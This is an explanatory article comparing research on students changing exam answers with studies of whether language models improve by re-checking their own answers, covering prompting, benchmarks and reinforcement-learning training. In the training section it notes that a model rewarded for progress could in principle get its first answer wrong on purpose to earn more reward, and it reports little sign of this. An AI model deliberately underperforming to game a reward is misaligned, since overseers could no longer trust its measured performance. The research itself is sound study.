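Teachers get an even more selective picture, because students come to them about marks they lost. Rompolski describes students lamenting that they changed a right answer. Few students have a reason to visit a teacher about a wrong answer they corrected. A teacher can therefore hear the same complaint for decades, conclude in good faith that changing answers is dangerous, and pass the warning on to future teachers.

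Faucett recommends that teachers go through all the questions with a student, including the ones the student got right. Rompolski would like to do the same but says that teachers with hundreds of students seldom have time. Jain and colleagues suggest that students themselves count all three kinds of change on their practice tests, which some practice software does automatically. The count includes repairs that students forget and that don't appear on the list of missed questions, but a student would need many practice tests before the numbers meant much.

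### Changing an answer only for a reason

A more careful version of the advice still holds. Jain and colleagues tell students not to change an answer without a clear reason. A student tempted to switch should ask whether the case in the question contains conclusive evidence that another option is better. Uncertainty alone isn't a clear reason, because some uncertainty is normal on a hard exam.

Jain and colleagues want students to reason slowly and deliberately before they abandon an answer, and to check the answers they keep, which is quite different from trusting a gut feeling. A student who followed their advice would review every answer but change few of them. The last of their six steps for every question is to reread the question's final sentence and look for careless errors, such as marking the wrong option or naming a diagnosis when the question asks for a treatment.

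Many people who reject the blanket warning against changing answers still recommend changing one only for a good reason. Of the 59 pathology directors who explained why they had not given the warning, 18 said that the right choice depends on the situation. A trainee who remembers something important later in the exam should probably change the answer, and one who is still unsure should leave it. Lydia Liu, whose research at ETS found that changing answers raised test takers' scores on average, told Education Week that "if there is a good reason to change, make the change."

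Telling students to change an answer only when they have a reason, rather than never to change one, can affect who passes. Bultas and colleagues examined the computer logs of 892 nursing exams and found that changes had turned a fail into a pass on 39 exams and a pass into a fail on 11. A ban on changes would have reversed all 50 results, for a net loss of 28 passes. Requiring a reason would have allowed the corrections that had one, and might have prevented some of the 11 failures.

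Some evidence suggests that changes made for a clear reason are more likely to be correct. Procop and colleagues describe a study by Crabtree and colleagues of a first-year medical anatomy course. Students spent an average of 45 seconds on questions where they made a single wrong-to-right change, about as long as on questions they left unchanged. They spent just over two minutes on questions where they made a single right-to-wrong change. Someone who spots a misread word can fix the answer quickly, whereas someone with no clear reason may go back and forth. But students also take longer on hard questions and get them wrong more often, so the extra time may reflect difficulty rather than cause bad changes. The result is also evidence against the idea that quick changes are the risky ones, although a quick correction differs from a panicked change in the last minute.

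Students who go back and forth on an answer may lose more time than marks. In the Munich exam, Bauer and colleagues found that about 20 students changed the same answer more than once. On average, 78% of these further changes replaced one wrong answer with another, and only about 4% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. US medical licensing exams allow about 90 seconds per question, so a student who spends two minutes undecided loses the time for another question they might have got right.

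*Beyond the Bubble* (Hardy, Kostal and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from making students explain their answers when they re-checked them. In the first experiment, 105 undergraduates read a geology text, answered eight questions and then saw the same questions again with their answers. On the second pass, fifty of them had to explain each choice in writing, while the others only kept or changed it. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.3% in the group that wrote explanations and from 65.7% to 68.2% in the other. The groups did not differ reliably, although explaining took more than six times as long. In a second experiment with 298 students, written explanations again had no detectable effect on scores or on how often students changed answers.

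Accuracy did vary with the kind of explanation students gave. When they gave a reason based on the concepts in the text, the odds that their answer was right were 2.8 times the odds for an admitted guess. For explanations such as "It sounded right", the odds were 1.5 times those for a guess, which modestly supports trusting a feeling of recognition. When Hardy and colleagues reanalysed explanations from 163 students in earlier experiments, conceptual reasons still did better than guesses, but explanations such as "It sounded right" did not.

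A good reason is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, probably because students who understand the material are better at answering and explaining. Asking students for a reason doesn't give them that understanding, and they can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer. These experiments may have understated the benefit of reflection, since students in both groups had to rate their confidence in every answer. Even so, the experiments provide no evidence that simply having to justify each choice raises a student's score.

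There is even less evidence that anxious students in particular should avoid changing answers. Jain and colleagues draw on their experience as coaches and on a general theory of reasoning, and they acknowledge the lack of data on strategies for these exams. Faucett, who has also coached many students, thinks telling anxious students to go with their gut is unhelpful because they may not trust it. She suggests that they flag a difficult question without marking an answer, finish the exam, then return to it and commit to one answer. This avoids agonising over a change, but a student who runs out of time will leave a blank where a guess might have scored.

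Jain and colleagues also ask for *conclusive* evidence, which is a rather high standard. By the rule above, a student who gives a new option a 45% chance and the first answer a 35% chance should switch, even though the evidence isn't conclusive. The Munich students who heard that changing helps when in doubt made more changes than their classmates and gained at least as much from each one. For students who are already cautious, a reason that makes the new option look more likely is enough. If the two options look equally likely, keeping the first answer loses no marks on average and leaves more time for the next question.

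## The case against asking a language model to re-check

The advice to change an answer only for a good reason assumes that the answerer can recognise one. The main objection to asking a language model to re-check its work is that it often can't. When told to look for mistakes, it may flag one that isn't there and replace a right answer with a wrong one. The second pass also takes time and money that could be spent on something more useful.

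*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. A multiple-choice question asked what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose a puncture wound. When asked to find problems with that answer, it replied that fencers normally use blunted swords, even though the question specified a sharp one, and changed its answer to "competition".

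### Gains that depended on the answer key

Shortly before that paper, several teams had reported that language models could do better on reasoning tests by criticising and revising their own answers. Huang and colleagues found that two of the best-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never had to reconsider a first answer that was right.

They ran the tests with and without the key to see how much this mattered. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table gives the percentage of right answers.

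| Model and benchmark | First answer | After re-checking with the key | After re-checking without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when re-checking used the answer key and fell when it didn't. With the key, no right answer gets changed to a wrong one, so re-checking can't lower the score, however badly the model judges its own work.

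Blind guessing would look like self-correction under these rules. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. Someone who crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would have a one-in-four chance of being right on the first retry and a one-in-three chance on the second. Together, the two retries would fix half the errors and add 12.1 points. GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points, slightly more than guessing would have added. GPT-4 gained 3.5 points, less than the 9 that guessing would have added.

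Reitich later re-examined the arithmetic result that GPT-4 got without the answer key and discussed the fall to 183 right answers. A second round of re-checking cut the total to 178.

GPT-3.5 had to review its previous answer "and find problems", which implies that there are some and may have biased the results. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three instructions with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. One began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." They tested each model with each instruction on two benchmarks for two rounds, and all 24 scores were below the model's first score.

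Some of those losses were tiny. GPT-4-Turbo answered 200 questions on each benchmark, and after two rounds of re-checking under the mildest instruction, it got one fewer right on each. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the instruction. The results are good evidence that re-checking did not help the stronger model, but only the weaker one clearly became much less accurate.

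### Weak first attempts and cheaper alternatives

A second pass can also look useful because the first instruction left something out. In one task from an earlier study of a method called Self-Refine, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first instruction didn't make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback step had the model check which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they instead told the model at the outset to include all the words, its first attempt used 81.8% of them, and revision cut that to 75.1%.

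Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied this kind of scrutiny to the whole field. Their survey separates three questions that researchers had often run together:

- Can a model improve its best first answer using only its own abilities?
- Can it improve that answer with outside help, such as a search engine or a program that runs code?
- Is the final answer better than another method would have produced?

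Each question needs a different experiment. A study of the first question can't use the answer key or begin with a poor instruction. A study of the second has to give the model the same help with its first answer as with its revision, where possible. If the model can search the web only while revising, any improvement may show only that web search helps.

This sorting ruled out much of the positive evidence on the first question. RCI and Reflexion had used the answer key. Self-Refine had started from weak or wrong instructions, and a study of harmful content had not asked the model to avoid such content in its first response. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions, using only feedback it had been prompted to produce. They made exceptions for tasks where answers are unusually easy to check, for reliable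 outside feedback and for models extensively trained in correction.

That conclusion is narrower than the claim that models can't correct themselves. The survey mainly covers papers up to May 2024, and Kamoi and colleagues note that most experiments used simple review instructions, so better instructions might work. A later addition to the survey mentions OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to recognise its own mistakes while working on a problem.

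The third question concerns the extra computation that re-checking requires. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one round of re-checking took three calls to the model, while a single answer took one. Extra calls can also be used for voting, in which the model answers the same question several times from scratch and the most common answer wins. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K problems. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time. With nine responses per problem, debate raised accuracy to 83.0% and voting raised it to 88.2%. Debate is more elaborate than simple re-checking, but the comparison shows that a method can improve on the first answer and still be a worse use of extra calls than voting.

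### A mixed record on newer models

Zhang's study is the broadest recent one, covering 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Besides BoolQ and GSM8K, it uses Corr2Cause, a set of yes/no questions about whether a pattern of correlations supports a causal claim. The counts of rises and ties below, and the changes in points, are calculated from Zhang's scores.

| | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
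| Models tested | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Accuracy fell | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy rose | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| No change | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest loss (points) | 60.9 | 12.1 | 41.2 |
| Largest gain (points) | 1.7 | 25.5 | 27.6 |

A second pass lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Across all three benchmarks, accuracy fell in 39 cases, rose in 38 and stayed the same in five.

BoolQ provides the best evidence against re-checking. Of the 20 losses on it, 12 were under one percentage point, but five models lost more than four points and none gained even two. Models usually did well on BoolQ at first, so they had few errors to correct. When Zhang tried five differently worded instructions on 11 models, average accuracy on BoolQ fell under all five, though it fell least under a neutral one.

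The largest loss is hard to interpret. Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which a coin toss would score about 50%. Either the model reversed many right answers or the scoring script couldn't read its second answers.

The GSM8K losses are less convincing still, because nine of the ten came from models that began below 50%. Eighteen of the 28 models began that low, including the large Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%. Such low scores, like Llama-3.1-8B's 17.4%, suggest a problem with the set-up. Of the ten models that began above 50%, nine gained, two of them negligibly, and one lost 0.3 points.

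Some of the Corr2Cause gains may be equally misleading. Three models had the same first score, 84.77%, probably because each gave the same answer to every question, or nearly every question. A model that began well below that score could have improved on the second pass just by giving the more common answer more often, without noticing any mistake. Zhang's results therefore don't support a general rule for or against re-checking, and they don't cover the leading commercial models.

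### False criticism of right answers

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining why re-checking fails. It collects 1,340 university-level materials science problems from ten textbooks and tests self-correction on the text-only ones, using five models that answer without reasoning at length first: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. All five are now more than a year old.

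Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, for a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. Four of the five models scored lower with self-correction than with a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 dropped the most, from 67.0% to 62.8%, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.3 points.

The models began with about two-thirds of their answers right. By a rough estimate, re-checking led them to repair 14% of their wrong answers and spoil 10% of their right ones. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is around 58%. The models started above that, so re-checking lowered their accuracy.

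Zhang and colleagues then looked at why right answers in the MatSciBench runs had become wrong. In 69.6% of cases, the model had criticised a correct answer for an error that wasn't there, then changed the answer. Needless changes to rounding or precision accounted for another 8.7%, new calculation errors for 6.9%, confused knowledge for 6.0% and invented conditions for 5.4%. The remaining 3.3% or so were errors in extracting the final answer.

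In 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong after a re-check, the model repeated the same answer. Checking a materials science solution takes much the same knowledge as producing one, so a model that picked the wrong formula the first time may well accept it the second time.

Re-checking hurt most on easy problems, where people would have the least reason to ask for it. The loss was 2.6 points on easy problems, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones, as the break-even rule would predict if the two rates stayed similar.

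The instruction must have caused some of the false criticism. Like GPT-3.5 in the earlier experiments, the models had to review their answers and find problems with them. A model that follows instructions will tend to report a problem whether or not there is one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a more careful prompt, which tells the model to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake. The 69.6% figure comes from a leading instruction and may be much lower with a prompt like this.

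But telling a model it can keep its answer doesn't always prevent needless changes. In *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, Krishna (2023) told GPT-3.5 to check the facts behind its answers and keep its first response if it found no errors. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The rate of changes from right to wrong was about 45%, compared with about 15% for changes from wrong to right. When asked how Canada came to be part of the UK, the model first chose the correct option, that Canada isn't part of the UK, then changed its answer at each of the next three checks.

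The same model was much better at making its writing less offensive. One round of revision cut the average toxicity score of its sentences from 0.31 to 0.18 in one of Krishna's two settings. Models may be better at detecting insults than factual errors, so the case against re-checking is strongest for questions of fact and reasoning.

### People and models on the same tasks

Perhaps these questions are just hard to re-check for anyone. The comparison of people and models by Tao and colleagues tests that. Each person or model answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and could keep or replace that answer. The three tasks were:

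- **Film ratings.** Read one of 908 film reviews and estimate the rating out of ten that went with it. The score is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the estimates and the true ratings, so lower is better.
- **Maths explanations.** Read a maths question, one chosen answer to it (which may be wrong) and four lines of reasoning, then pick the reasoning that best leads to that answer. There are 709 questions, from a benchmark called MalAlgoQA.
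- **Order of events.** Answer one of 250 questions about when things happened in a written account, from a benchmark called TISER.

The table shows scores before and after the second pass. The last row is the average for individual people.

| | Film ratings (error) | Maths explanations (% right) | Order of events (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
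| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

People improved on all three tasks, but every model got worse at film ratings, and the models' scores barely changed on the other two.

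People had more room to improve on film ratings and the order of events because they began with the worst scores there. Even after revising, the average person's film ratings were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models. But a lower starting point can't explain people's five-point gain on the maths task, where they began at 83.0%, above four of the models.

A single pair of scores can mislead, because a model may give different answers each time it runs. Tao and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times and compared its revised answers with fresh ones given without seeing its earlier work. All five models did reliably worse at film ratings when they revised. On the maths task, four showed no reliable difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two points lower. Claude did better by revising on the order-of-events task, scoring 54.8% compared with 53.0% when it started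 afresh. That difference is too consistent to put down to chance, although Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly from revising.

In a maths experiment with up to five passes, whatever gain there was came almost entirely from the first revision.

Tao and colleagues also gave the maths task to two newer OpenAI models, running each five times. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, which could be chance. GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, which is less likely to be chance. These results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but they cover only one task, and GPT-5-mini had little room to improve. Oddly, the smaller model also scored more than 12 points higher, so GPT-5.2's result may not reflect how well it can do.

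### Revising someone else's answer

The models might have failed because their first answers contained little they could use. To test this, Tao and colleagues had people revise the models' answers, models revise people's answers, and models revise one another's. They subtracted the share of harmful revisions from the share of helpful ones.

When people revised answers, overall accuracy stayed the same or improved for nearly every source on every task. That included film ratings from models that had been more accurate than the people's own first attempts. When models revised other models' film ratings, they nearly always made them less accurate overall. On the maths task, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest model to begin with, improved answers from a wide range of sources.

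Models did tend to improve people's film ratings. Tao and colleagues think this was a side effect of the models pulling ratings towards their usual guesses, which helps when the original rating is inaccurate but hurts when it is accurate. They acknowledge that other explanations could fit the film results.

The exchange measures more than the ability to spot mistakes, because a person who revises a model's answer also has a second opinion. Two independent estimates of a film rating are often better than one, even if neither party notices an error. But models that revised other models' answers also had a second opinion, and they mostly didn't benefit from it. Poor first answers therefore don't explain the models' results well.

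### How fair the comparison is

Tao and colleagues studied paid online workers in India with at least a high-school education, about 10 to 15 for each task. The workers were not experts, and some may have hurried through the first pass. Those who did could easily improve by reading the question properly the second time. The study therefore shows that these workers benefited from a second look, but not how much a careful expert would gain.

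People may also have had more help than the comparison implies. On the second pass, they sometimes revised their own answers and sometimes revised someone else's. Tao and colleagues combine the two when they report how much people agreed. If they also combined them when calculating accuracy, part of the human improvement came from seeing another person's answer.

A bigger problem is that the wording of the second pass may have encouraged the model to disagree with the earlier answer. It presented that answer as the work of "another annotator", even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. It added that the model didn't have to agree and shouldn't simply copy the earlier explanation. People received the same wording, but a model may be more inclined than a person to treat an invitation to disagree as a request.

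Tao and colleagues checked this by repeating the film task with a neutral instruction to revise only if the models identified a specific error. The models then changed far fewer ratings, and the harm shrank but did not disappear. Part of the harm shown in the table therefore came from the wording, and a more cautious prompt should cause smaller losses on similar tasks.

The prompt is a less convincing explanation for the maths result. With the same wording, which invited disagreement, the models' scores barely changed, while people's rose by five points. A neutral prompt might have prevented a few harmful changes, but telling the models to revise less often would not by itself have helped them correct more of their mistakes.

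## The case for asking a language model to re-check

Asking a model to re-check has a good chance of helping when an answer is much easier to check than to find. It may take a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them in a minute. On questions like this, a model can discover that its first answer is wrong without already knowing the right one. A model that gets a fact wrong the first time, however, will probably get it wrong again when it checks.

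### A puzzle that is easier to check than to solve

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability. Each puzzle has some variables, which can be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. A clause offers alternatives, and at least one of them must hold. To solve the puzzle, you choose true or false for every variable so that all the clauses hold at once. Here is a tiny puzzle with three variables:

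- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

Suppose a model's first answer makes all three variables true. The first clause holds because A is true, and the second holds because C is true. The third fails because it holds only if B or C is false. Checking each clause once shows that the answer is wrong and which variables might fix it. Making C false would satisfy the third clause but break the second, while making B false satisfies all three.

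Finding a solution from scratch is harder than checking one, which only requires looking at each clause once. Three variables allow eight combinations, two of which solve this puzzle. Each extra variable doubles the number, so 20 variables allow more than a million. Good solving programs avoid trying every combination, but no known method is fast on every puzzle.

A model that checks every clause correctly has no reason to change a right answer, so its harm rate is zero and re-checking can't lower its score. How much its score rises depends on the recovery rate, because a model can detect that a clause fails and still not correct the answer.

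### Results on satisfiability

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, using 234 satisfiability puzzles and five models. They first asked the model for a solution and explained what satisfies a clause. They then showed it its own answer and told it to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier, check the clauses one by one, and either confirm or correct the answer. The recovery and harm rates in the table are derived from their results.

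| Model | First answer (% right) | After re-checking (% right) | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 58% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

Across the five models, the second pass corrected 212 answers and changed seven from right to wrong, by far the best result for self-correction in the prompting experiments described so far. Five of those seven were Mistral Large's, which is 2.1% of all its puzzles and 6.2% of the ones it had solved on the first pass.

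Part of the gain may come from the instruction to check clause by clause, which only the second prompt included. Stav and colleagues made sure that the second prompt added no new information about the task, but a good procedure can help as much as information. If the first prompt had also told the model to check each clause before answering, the first scores might have been higher, as happened when Huang and colleagues improved Self-Refine's first instruction. The experiment also doesn't show whether voting among several fresh answers would have gained as much with the same amount of compute.

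A short computer program can check a satisfiability puzzle perfectly, so nobody needs a language model for that. The result matters more for tasks with clear conditions that nobody has turned into a program, such as fitting a timetable to a page of written requests.

### Which other tasks gain

Stav and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task. Here the model answered, criticised its answer and then wrote a new one. To see which tasks this helped with most, the researchers had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each kind on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires.

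They used a rank correlation to compare these scores with the average gain across the five models. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, and puzzles about who is lying gained 13.4. Film recommendations, which have no clear test of a right answer, lost 4.3 points.

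First-answer accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain from re-checking (0.05), so the pattern isn't explained just by some tasks having more errors to fix. But there were only 23 kinds of task, and two language models judged how easy each was to verify. There were also clear exceptions. Bracket-matching tasks had the highest verification score but gained only 3.1 points, and a reasoning-heavy geometry task lost 2.1.

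The gains were less reliable on multiple-choice questions, the format closest to an exam. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after re-checking. It covers the open-answer and multiple-choice parts of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | BIG-Bench, open answer | BIG-Bench, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
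|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro row combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam.

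Re-checking slightly lowered the scores of Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks. On 400 questions, Mistral corrected 34 wrong answers and changed 39 right ones to wrong, while Haiku corrected 51 and changed 53 to wrong. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the models clearly changed many answers without being able to distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

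The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence for re-checking than they look. Haiku got 22 of the 200 questions right at first. When it re-checked, it changed 17 of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 others, for a net gain of five. Haiku overturned about three-quarters of its right answers, so it was closer to answering the questions again than to checking its answers. It gained only because it had so few right answers to lose. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, where reflection helped when most of a model's attempts were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right.

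When re-checking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones on the open-answer tasks and 3.5% on the multiple-choice tasks, compared with 24% and 38% for Haiku. It corrected only about 9% of its wrong open answers, so its gain was small. If other strong models behave the same way, they will lose few right answers by re-checking, though they may not gain many either.

Word games gave mixed results. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku changed 99% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Frequent revision can't fully explain the drop, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since Mistral's score at Wordle, a word-guessing game, fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it didn't change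 any guesses on review.

### When the first answer is unfinished

A second experiment also found that re-checking helps more in maths than in common-sense questions. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, test each of its answers in at least two ways, such as putting the answer back into the problem or solving the problem another way. The model was told to change an answer only if the answer failed. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 75.5% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and fell from 76.5% to 72.3% on CommonsenseQA.

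Extra room to finish explains the maths gain more simply than error-spotting does. Many first attempts were cut off by a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Dip and colleagues doubled the limit and skipped the second pass, the model scored 76.0% and used over a third fewer tokens than the two passes combined.

Results on GSM8K support this explanation. Re-checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 unfinished attempts and lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 finished ones. Anyone who sees a large gain from re-checking should therefore first find out whether the model had enough room to finish its original attempt.

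### The 2024 argument for neutral prompts

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024), an earlier defence of self-correction, blamed the method's failures on experiments that used prompts hinting at a mistake and a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it is less likely to change its verdict on an answer at random.

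In one example, a model correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When prompted to find problems with that answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". With a neutral prompt to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

With neutral prompts and zero temperature, re-checking raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA only slightly, from 75.9% to 76.0% when the model gave its verdict before its reasons and to 76.5% when it gave its reasons first. In another test, the model first answered without writing out any reasoning. Re-checking that answer with reasons first raised accuracy from 75.4% to 75.9%, which is no better than asking for reasoning in the first place.

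Neutral wording probably prevents some needless changes, but later results show that combining it with zero temperature doesn't guarantee a gain. Stav and colleagues ran five models at zero temperature and told them to judge their answers neutrally on the reasoning tasks, and two of the models still scored slightly lower on multiple choice after re-checking.

### Training a model to correct itself

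Training might make a model better at revising its answers, even if prompts can't do so reliably. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and competition maths problems. Before training, the model got 52.6% of the problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second.

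The researchers first tried the obvious method, which was to collect cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one and train it to imitate them. These examples didn't show the model when to leave an answer alone, and it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose to 55.4% on first attempts but was only 41.2% on second attempts. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right prevented most of these losses, but second attempts then scored only 0.4 points higher than first attempts.

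Another version paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts and produced a gain of 1.8 points. Adding pairs of right answers taught the model to make almost no changes, and both attempts scored 55.0%.

Imitation has another weakness, because training changes the mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a stored set of old errors but worse at correcting the new ones it was making.

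Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely, so the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But rewarding a correct second answer doesn't necessarily teach the model to correct itself. It can earn the reward by improving a poor first answer, or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and in the experiment the model increasingly repeated its first answer.

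Kumar and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. In the first, they rewarded right second answers while penalising the model if its first answers moved away from those of the untrained model. It couldn't succeed just by getting better at first answers, so it had to learn to revise. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers and added a bonus for progress between them. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

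reward for the second answer = *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. The table shows the rewards when *α* is 2, leaving out a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

| First → second answer | Reward for first | Reward for second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
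| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The bonus strongly rewards fixing a wrong answer and heavily penalizes spoiling a right one. When *α* is above 1, a model gets more reward for fixing a wrong first answer than for being right twice, so it could in principle gain by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. There is little sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time, close to the 61.8% of a version trained to answer only once.

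After training, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points. Before training, it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, so the paper's headline figure is an improvement of 15.6 points. The model had mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, since 14.4 points of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones.

On programming problems, training also made Gemini 1.0 Pro better at repairing its mistakes. It corrected about 17% of its wrong programs before training and about 32% after. The gain from its second pass rose from 3.0 points to 12.2.

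After special training, this model also gained more from revising its answers than from using the same computation to vote among more fresh ones. With a budget of 32 solutions per maths problem, voting among 32 fresh answers gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 and revising each one gained 10.5. The training was necessary, because the version trained to answer once lost 2.4 points on its second attempts, although its first attempts were better.

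### Models that check themselves while reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they give a final answer, and they often check that working without being asked. A model may reach an answer, write "wait", and try another method before submitting. Researchers can mark each point where the model reaches an answer in its working, then compare the first answer with the one submitted.

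*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and submitted answers of eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the reflections, the re-checks after a first answer, kept the same answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even so, the submitted answers were more accurate than the first ones for all eight models, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest model, went from 89.1% to 90.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 81.2% to 84.7%.

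Accuracy rose in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, stayed the same in two and fell in three. These results are uncertain because another language model had to find the answers in the working, and people who checked a sample judged about 6% of its extractions wrong, which is more than the gain itself. But a separate test also suggests that continuing past the first answer helps. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

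In that test, stopping reflection early also saved 30% of the tokens. The models tended to reflect more on easier problems, where they had fewer mistakes to find. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar waste in four open-weight models, including QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 labelled the checks in their working, most of which concerned intermediate steps, and classed about 85% to 95% as only confirming what the model had already worked out. A check that finds no error can still be worth making, but skipping checks that similar past cases suggested were unnecessary cut token use by up to 20%, with little effect on accuracy.

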